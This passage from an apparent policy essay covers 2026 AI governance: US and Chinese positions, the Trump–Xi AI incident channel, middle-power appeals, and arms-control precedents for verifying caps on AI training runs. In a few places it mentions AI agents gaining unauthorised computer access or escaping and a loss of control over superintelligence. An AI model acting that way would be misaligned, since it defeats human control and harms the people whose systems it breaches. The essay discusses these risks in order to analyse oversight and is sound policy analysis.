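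Trump cited national security. Anthropic had developed Mythos to find software flaws so that defenders could fix them, but cybersecurity experts feared it would also help attackers, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Fortune (2026) reports that over two months the administration restricted some frontier models and selectively released others, with few rules and little transparency.

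Kratsios also told the Security Council that the US government had worked with leading AI companies to test the abilities of new models, and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. The tests are the closest American counterpart to the pre-release reviews that other governments want, though they look more like cooperation with companies than a licensing system.

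The June order is good evidence that Washington will act against the interests of one of its leading companies when its own officials think a model is dangerous. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger, but called the reaction "strictly nationalist". The order controlled who could use finished models, but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. One would also expect a racing state to keep a powerful system out of foreign hands. The UN Panel's first report was still weeks away, so it can't have prompted the order.

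### China

China supports international bodies but refuses to slow its AI development. It voted for the Panel and has called for a UN role in governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council at the same September meeting that governments should agree on a global framework "at an early date". He also attacked Pax Silica, without naming it, as an exclusive circle that forces countries to pick sides.

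The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, became an intergovernmental organisation on 29 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* describes WAICO as part of a Chinese effort to extend the contest for AI dominance beyond China's borders. India has stayed out because it and China distrust each other, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. WAICO is four months old, and it is too early to know whether it would examine Chinese models as closely as foreign ones.

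Xi speaks about the danger much more openly than Trump does. In June he warned of a "loss of control", and in July he said countries must work together to keep AI under human control. He repeated the point at the White House in September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports his remarks alongside a social media post in which Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

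Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government sees calls to slow AI development as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Beijing was responding to a proposal from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had paired slower development with tighter export controls to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible". China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance.

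A Chinese official could believe everything Xi has said about loss of control and still read Amodei's proposal as a plan to keep China in second place. The Brussels Times adds that China appears to be narrowing the gap in advanced models and is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A limit agreed now would therefore bind China just as its position improved. Roussel and colleagues' model similarly implies that the country that is behind keeps going at levels of danger that would already persuade the leading country to stop.

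None of these endorsements carries an obligation. China gave up nothing by voting for a Panel that has no right to inspect Chinese laboratories and no mandate to study military AI. The Tribune's commentary concludes that Beijing is content to claim the moral high ground while "conceding nothing on capability". That may be a little harsh, since China regulates its own AI companies in detail. But an offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be much better evidence of restraint than another vote.

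### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have been more willing to deal with each other than with an international body. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm it. In September, both governments agreed to one in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had prepared for the agreement during about eight hours of talks in New York.

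The American document is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, whose next exchange is due by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The name reflects Trump's view that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and does not limit the talks to AI far beyond human ability.

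Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. Bessent described the most specific result on CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed on human involvement in any military decision made with AI. In China's more general account of the meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

| Outcome | Who put it on record | What is still open |
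|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September) | Both governments, in writing | What the two sides will disclose |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments, in writing | Which incidents count, and what notice each side owes |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications (September) | China's Foreign Ministry, in writing, as something the two sides had agreed to sign | Its terms |
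| AI always under human control (November) | China, in its written account of Xi's remarks | What either side must do |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent, in an interview | Which actions count as major, and who would check |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI (November) | Trump, at a press conference | What they are |

The November agreement on military decisions therefore rests on one American official's account. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* points out that Bessent's statement left unclear whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that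 Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks. This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

Such a promise would be hard to check even if it were put in writing. An officer who studies an AI system's recommendation and one who approves it in two seconds both count as human involvement, and a foreign government could rarely tell which had happened.

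Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead in the AI race (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also described American companies' place at the frontier as the best defence against Chinese models, which he called dangerous. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* likewise reports his view that competition would not affect the agreement. The agreement restricts how the armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build more powerful systems, so it is the kind of measure a racing state can accept.

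The incident channel could do more only if the two governments decide what it is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to use it for. The Tribune contrasts the channel with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, when both sides knew what counted as a nuclear incident.

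Experts who spoke to VOA, the American public broadcaster, suggested possible thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would start with an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders to hear quickly about anything that involves nuclear command systems.

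A government warned through the channel would learn that something had gone wrong in the other country, but the warning would do little to assure it that the other side was holding back. Disclosing an embarrassing accident on time could still build some trust.

### The middle powers

On 21 September, while Washington and Beijing were preparing for Xi's visit, Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The text published by Finland's president lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so counts of 22 countries are too high. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

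The Call's signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise. Most ambitiously, they ask UN members to explore a new institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify the capability thresholds at which governments would meet.

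The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes. A government could therefore have signed without giving up any training runs. The United States, China, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea did not sign.

France did not sign either (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026), although Macron was part of the diplomacy around the Call. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes him discussing AI regulation with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, while Norway's prime minister was recruiting signatories by text message. Days after the launch, Macron said he favoured an international AI organisation, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на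 изкуствения интелект*.

Macron then organised his own appeal. On 9 November about 50 leaders, executives and researchers met by video link, and France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting Paris call for AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI also signed, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The signatories support independent evaluations, common standards for reporting incidents and ways to shut a model down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Macron's office announced neither a timetable nor penalties.

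Bessent and the prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their governments were not among the six that signed. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* also reports that all three attended. Attending without signing is mild opposition at most, and it was friendlier than anything the United States had offered the UN.

These appeals are a weak test of the racing argument. The countries that signed host few frontier projects, so they were mainly promising to restrain companies based elsewhere. Several of the countries that stayed out do not lead in AI either. Britain offered its AI Security Institute's expertise at the Paris meeting and wants to put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency. Japan stressed that states may monitor models in different ways. India has long argued that AI rules must not lock in the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. Fear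 of a rival does not obviously explain any of these positions.

Some critics think the middle powers are also neglecting what they can already do. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His proposal would affect the American developers of frontier models only if the American government or European courts were willing to act against them. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a slower route, a UN framework convention on AI safeguards modelled on the approach to climate change.

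### Is racing the reason?

American politicians often cite the race to justify their positions on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that rushing AI rules into law would mean losing the race to China, and Trump was still saying in November that "whoever wins SI wins". But people also cite a foreign rival to justify what they want for other reasons, and several other explanations fit parts of the record.

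One possible explanation is that Trump and some of his advisers don't believe in the danger. Trump's talk of a conspiracy supports this, although the June order shows that his administration takes some AI risks seriously, at least when the threat is an attacker with a powerful tool. Wang thinks US officials do consider AI risky but worry more about competition with China. A serious accident at an American laboratory would help show which explanation is right. If Washington then restrained its own companies while China's position stayed the same, that would indicate disbelief had been a large part of the problem. If officials admitted the danger but still refused to stop because of China, the evidence for Wang's explanation would be much stronger.

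Offering a verified limit on both countries would also be informative, but a rejection would be ambiguous. A government might refuse because it saw no danger, or because it expected to win the race and preferred that to a mutual limit. Trump's belief that the US has a long lead makes the second reason plausible. If he became more interested in a limit as the lead shrank, without new evidence about the danger, that would show that his confidence in winning had been holding him back.

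Money is another possible reason. Trump told Fox News in November that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, resisted it. The Brussels Times suspects that commercial motives also lay behind the support, because a slowdown that included China would preserve American companies' lead.

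Chip sales to China help separate money from rivalry as motives, because they earn American companies money but strengthen the rival. A government that cared only about the race would forbid them. Washington has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, and Trump has suggested that China could buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The June order points the other way, since it took customers from an American company in the name of security. Neither motive alone explains both decisions well.

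Dislike of the UN explains a good deal of the American vote against the Panel in February. The AI race can't be the whole reason, since China is in the same race and voted for the Panel, and Paraguay voted against it without any frontier AI to protect. But the United States also stayed out of the Paris call, which was not a UN project and was backed mostly by governments allied with it. It has been more receptive where it can control the terms. In June the G7, a group of large industrialised democracies, pledged closer coordination on frontier AI and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models.

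Domestic politics may soon provide a better test. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and a group of Democratic lawmakers had asked Johnson in September to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. If the new Congress passes a mandatory testing law in 2027 while the contest with China is unchanged, the earlier resistance came more from who held power in Washington than from the pressure of the race. A presidential veto would make the result harder to interpret, as would any new reason to fear China, which might turn politicians of either party against restrictions.

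Because China is behind, its motives need a separate test. Its leaders may reject a slowdown because they doubt American good faith, want to be first, or expect to catch up anyway. If China caught up and then proposed a limit with inspections, its present refusal would seem to come mainly from distrust of a freeze that favoured America. If it caught up and still refused, the desire to win would seem more important.

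On the evidence so far, racing explains why governments refuse to slow down much better than it explains how they have treated safety bodies. The United States and China both reject a slower pace, and each cites the other's advantage. They disagree about safety bodies, which matter little to the race, and American suspicion of the UN and China's wish to shape global rules probably explain that disagreement better than racing does.

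### What the two capitals might still do

In September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. By November, Trump was telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But on the day he met Xi, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may see no contradiction if he objects to an international regulator rather than to regulation itself.

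The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that nobody should count them out either. The best argument for this view is what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces the risks from its own systems because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. This doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. Even during a race, a government has good reason to prevent its own AI agents from breaking into its hospitals. This approach works for measures that barely slow development, but it gives no government a reason to abandon a frontier training run while its rival continues.

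Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong way to engage China. She suggests sharing good practice in cybersecurity, working together to keep AI away from terrorists, and opening technical talks between lower-level officials. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest September results may already be close to the most US-China relations allow. He argued that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

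There may be little time for even modest steps. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, expects more tit-for-tat measures once the new Congress meets in January. Guo Shan, an economist at the research firm Hutong, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made AI safety talks less likely. She said Beijing no longer knows whom it can talk to in Washington.

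An early sign of progress would be a domestic rule requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Triolo told VOA that each country would need such a rule first, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Either government could adopt the rule without waiting for its rival or the UN. Without it, a government may not learn of the next escaped agent until the company chooses to disclose it, and may have nothing to report through the channel before then.

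## What earlier arms rivalries show about advice and treaties

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also had no reliable way to learn what was happening inside the other country. Scientists from both sides spent 20 years developing a reliable way to detect nuclear tests, and testing continued for most of that time. Their work is a close precedent for an international group of experts advising governments in a race.

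### Seismologists across the Iron Curtain

To verify a ban on all nuclear tests, governments had to be able to detect underground explosions and tell them from earthquakes. In September 1957 the United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, announced that instruments had detected the shock no more than 400 kilometres away. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that seismologists protested and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a doubtful reading from Alaska. The commission wanted to keep testing, which made it a poor judge of whether a ban could be verified.

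When experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958, the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land. These would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. The Soviet Union expected about 20 of these unexplained events a year and the United States about 100. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, President Kennedy's talks with Moscow on banning all tests failed in 1962 and 1963 because the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections. Instead, they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them, and continued testing underground.

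In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva took up a Swedish proposal and created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. Its seismologists came from the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states and non-aligned countries such as India. The conference asked them what stations, communications and data centres the world would need to detect and identify seismic events, not whether governments should stop testing.

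The Group's first report, in March 1978, described a network of more than 50 observatories. Each would promptly send out a few measurements, such as time and strength, for every event it detected, and would supply the full recording on request. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute that provided the Group's scientific secretary, writes in its history that this design became the basis of today's monitoring system. The Group tested its methods on real earthquakes in global trials in 1984 and 1991, with experimental data centres in places including Moscow and Arlington, Virginia. More than 50 countries joined a third trial, which began in 1995.

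None of this made the superpowers stop testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a full ban on nuclear tests in October 1977, but the talks lapsed at the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency and never resumed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union set off 287 nuclear explosions from 1976 to 1990, some for peaceful purposes, according to the yearly figures in Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that after the Cold War researchers compared recordings from NORSAR's seismic stations with American and Soviet records and found that the stations had registered every test. Poor detection therefore can't have been the main reason the tests continued, and both governments still wanted to develop and check their warheads.

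The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Governments negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 could build on a monitoring system that experts had already tried out. The treaty now has 179 parties, but it is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Even so, there have been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. Until one of them does, the monitoring stations give each government what it needs in a trust dilemma, a reason to believe that the others are holding back.

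Racing states let their experts join the Group because designing a way to check a limit did not oblige them to accept one. Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar group on how to verify nuclear disarmament, and their diplomats say its work would neither replace disarmament nor be a precondition for it, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. AI experts could likewise test ways to check a limit on training runs before any government agreed to one. Their job would be harder because the shock from an underground explosion crosses borders, while a training run sends out no comparable signal.

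### Ozone and the cost of staying out

Governments acted much faster on scientific advice about the ozone layer. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A 1985 convention committed governments to research but set no limits. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs and all parties to review the science at least every four years. As evidence of the damage grew, the parties replaced the halving with a complete phase-out.

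The Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Its trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-parties from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. Parties also had to list products that contained the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-parties. A country that refused to join could therefore lose foreign customers for its refrigerators as well as its supply of CFCs. A non-party could escape these bans by submitting data showing that it met the same limits, so the penalty depended on what a country did and not only on whether it had signed.

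Brack, who studied these rules, says they were meant to draw countries into the treaty and to keep production from moving to those that stayed out. The negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. Every UN member eventually joined, but the trade bans were only part of the reason. Poorer countries also received extra time to comply, as well as money from a fund that richer countries paid into, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

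Air samples have since exposed a serious breach. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, rose after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after scientists published their findings.

The ozone treaty is weak evidence about a race, because no country expected to dominate its rivals by making more CFCs. But it shows how an advisory body can gain influence when governments agree in advance to revisit binding limits in light of its findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed its science with similar care, but fossil fuels are harder to replace than CFCs, and no climate treaty has trade bans like the ozone treaty's. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the panel's first report in 1990.

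### Who disarms first?

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered the UN Atomic Energy Commission a plan to put the technology under international control. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, starting with uranium mining, and could inspect any country for secret projects. It would punish governments that cheated, and none could escape by using a Security Council veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

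Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

Each side proposed a timetable that required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs under Gromyko's before anyone could look for a Soviet project. The Americans had reason to fear such a project, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. The veto mattered because most UN members at the time sided with Washington, so Moscow expected an American-led majority to decide whether the Soviet Union had cheated and how to punish it.

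In the autumn of 1946 the scientific committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which included Soviet members, unanimously found nothing in the available facts that made effective control technically impossible. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

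Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that left him without a bomb, so a better timetable might not have helped. An AI agreement could still fail over the same question of who moves first, because the leading country would want to inspect its rival's data centres before slowing down, and the rival would want the leader to slow down before it let anyone in.

### A ban that nobody could check

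The United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

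Within about two years of signing, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked secretly on biological weapons. By the 1980s the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people (some estimates reach 60,000) and was working on anthrax, plague and smallpox. It was almost certainly the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but they could not visit the plant, and scientists disagreed about the evidence. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris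 Yeltsin admitted in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect, that Russia had inherited an illegal programme.

Soviet leaders had little reason to fear discovery, because a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If their superiors also believed this, they were racing against a programme that had closed years before, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no way to find out.

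McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that nations cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. The Soviet biological weapons programme is as strong an example as any. But the United States did not restart its own programme, even though it suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating. It had nuclear weapons to fall back on and thought biological weapons had little military value, which probably also explains why it had accepted a ban it could not verify. A government that thought superintelligence would decide the next war would be much less willing to rely on an unverified promise.

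Governments later spent years negotiating inspections for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that inspectors would miss violations and could expose the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Washington and Moscow managed to agree on missile inspections. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy a new mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe, and NATO decided to station American missiles there in response. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but these smaller ones were harder to count because their launchers could move at night. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), a study of failed and successful negotiations, explains how the two governments dealt with this problem.

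In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because inspectors would learn about missiles that the treaty did not cover. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors with the same access to American factories could have learned about radar and stealth technology.

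In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments knew the narrower inspections could miss some violations but thought the risk was acceptable.

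Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and could visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. They also kept a permanent watch outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and an American one in Utah.

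The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and neither country had a right to send inspectors to settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts the treaty among several abandoned agreements that had stabilised competition between East and West.

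Longer inspections might not have saved the INF Treaty, because they covered only declared sites and Russia could have developed a new missile elsewhere. The treaty worked best while both governments wanted it to, and Gorbachev badly needed to cut military spending. Still, it permanently eliminated existing missiles, which a mutual promise without inspectors would probably not have done.

### North Korea leaves

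Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months, the inspectors had evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to visit two sites where they suspected it had stored waste from this work. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March 1993 gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal.

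In 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day of the notice period left. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Other governments never agreed on whether this was legal.

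The inspectors did their job, and other governments had almost four years' warning between North Korea's withdrawal and its first nuclear test in October 2006. But they found no response that was both strong enough to change its mind and safe enough to use. An attack could have led to the shelling of Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. Governments can learn through good verification that a rival is breaking out of a treaty, but the warning is of limited use if they have no response ready.

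### Openness and the risk of attack

Governments could save a lot of money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see how to win a war against the country they inspect. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government could prove its compliance by allowing that access.

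In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. Access for inspectors raises the chance that the watching state will catch a violation. That chance has to be high enough to deter cheating, but the access must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces. Suppose deterring cheating requires at least a 60% chance of detection, but any access that raises the chance above 40% would expose the inspected state to attack. Then no inspection regime can satisfy both sides. If the safe maximum were 70%, they could agree on access that gives any chance of detection between 60% and 70%.

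A deal requires more inspection when a cheater could arm quickly or would gain a great deal, and when the forbidden activity resembles ordinary civilian work. States can safely allow less inspection when the places inspectors must visit contain other secrets. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military use, however tempting it was to cheat. Monitoring could then be perfect, so the watching state could respond to a violation as quickly as it would have without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race until a violation occurred.

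A state in the model can also break a deal openly, by shutting out inspectors before it starts to arm. This warns the other side immediately but denies it further inside information that it could use in an attack. North Korea did much the same in December 2002.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several very different rivalries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships and other large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, as they had in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the Admiralty feared that if France found out, it would stop trusting British promises of protection.

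Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by the time the United States invaded in 2003, yet it had obstructed inspections for years. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons. An AI laboratory that turned inspectors away could likewise be hiding a forbidden project, or only protecting its secrets from rivals.

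The arms races in the study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off matters even if it is absent elsewhere. But it doesn't explain everything, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics or to leaders who hoped for superiority. The test ban is hard for the theory to explain, because the superpowers kept testing for years while outsiders could detect their explosions. The Biological Weapons Convention is also difficult, because governments agreed to it without adequate monitoring. However, the United States had little to lose by signing, since it had already given up its own biological weapons.

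According to Coe and Vaynman, three things should make the trade-off milder. A trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying. Better sensors could monitor more from outside the country, as satellites did for the first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles in 1972. And open societies are easier to watch without special access. The third party would have to be hard to infiltrate, since the CIA infiltrated weapons inspections in Iraq. An AI safety body with American and Chinese members could in principle serve as that third party, but each government would wonder whom the other's experts were working for.

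### Battleships, bombers and data centres

A large AI data centre, like a battleship under construction, is hard to hide. Satellites can find the building and estimate its power use. But its purpose is hard to classify, as it was for an aircraft factory in the 1930s, because the same chips can be used to serve a hospital, train a frontier model or plan an air strike. A limit on computing power would therefore be easier to check than a limit on how it is used.

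Governments also have fewer suppliers to watch for AI than for nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. This concentration makes AI easier to limit, and in this respect AI is more like CFCs than like bacteria that countries can store in freezers.

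McBride and Thierer believe that AI would be much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code that no company or government would grant. This is a strong objection to a treaty requiring every model to be safe or to share certain values, but a weaker one to a cap on the size of training runs, because inspectors might need to know only how many chips were running and for how long, not what the model had learned. The INF sensor similarly identified a banned missile without revealing how the others worked.

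Any cap on a technology costs the economy more when the technology has valuable civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that governments want to restrain costly military competition without giving up those uses. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers between the wars could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have removed the need to tell tractors from tanks, but at an absurd cost to the economy. A ban on all large AI data centres would have the same defect. A cap on only the largest training runs would spare most current uses of AI, though companies and their customers would lose the benefits of the next models.

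Speed is a bigger problem for AI than it was for ships or missiles. A battleship took years to build, so even a slow spy could give useful warning, but a training run of weeks or months leaves much less time. Limits on AI could also go out of date faster. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres broke the INF Treaty in 2014 as clearly as it would have in 1988, but a cap on chips that was safe one year might be too loose the next, because better algorithms allow developers to reach a given ability with fewer chips. The parties to an AI treaty would need a way to revise its limits quickly, as the ozone treaty's parties did after each scientific review, and governments would have to agree to this before they knew what the new limits would be.

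The Soviet Union's missile factories belonged to the state, while most frontier AI developers are private companies. This could make inspections easier, since Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to hold fewer military secrets. For this reason, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors far better access to civilian plants than to military bases. But AI companies have valuable secrets of their own, and protecting American drug companies' secrets was one reason Washington rejected inspections for biological weapons. AI companies also sell to armed forces, and the more military work a data centre does, the less willing its government will be to let foreign inspectors in.

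The most hopeful difference from earlier arms rivalries is that advanced AI might endanger the country that builds it, even if no enemy responds. A government that believed this would have its own reason to stop, as governments did with CFCs, and would have less to gain from cheating. However, when an accident at a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of Soviet citizens, the Soviet government covered it up and continued the programme for another decade. A loss of control over superintelligence could threaten the survival of the state, which those deaths did not, but a government may not recognise a danger on that scale from the first accidents, especially if its officials have a project to protect.

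## When keeping an AI treaty would pay

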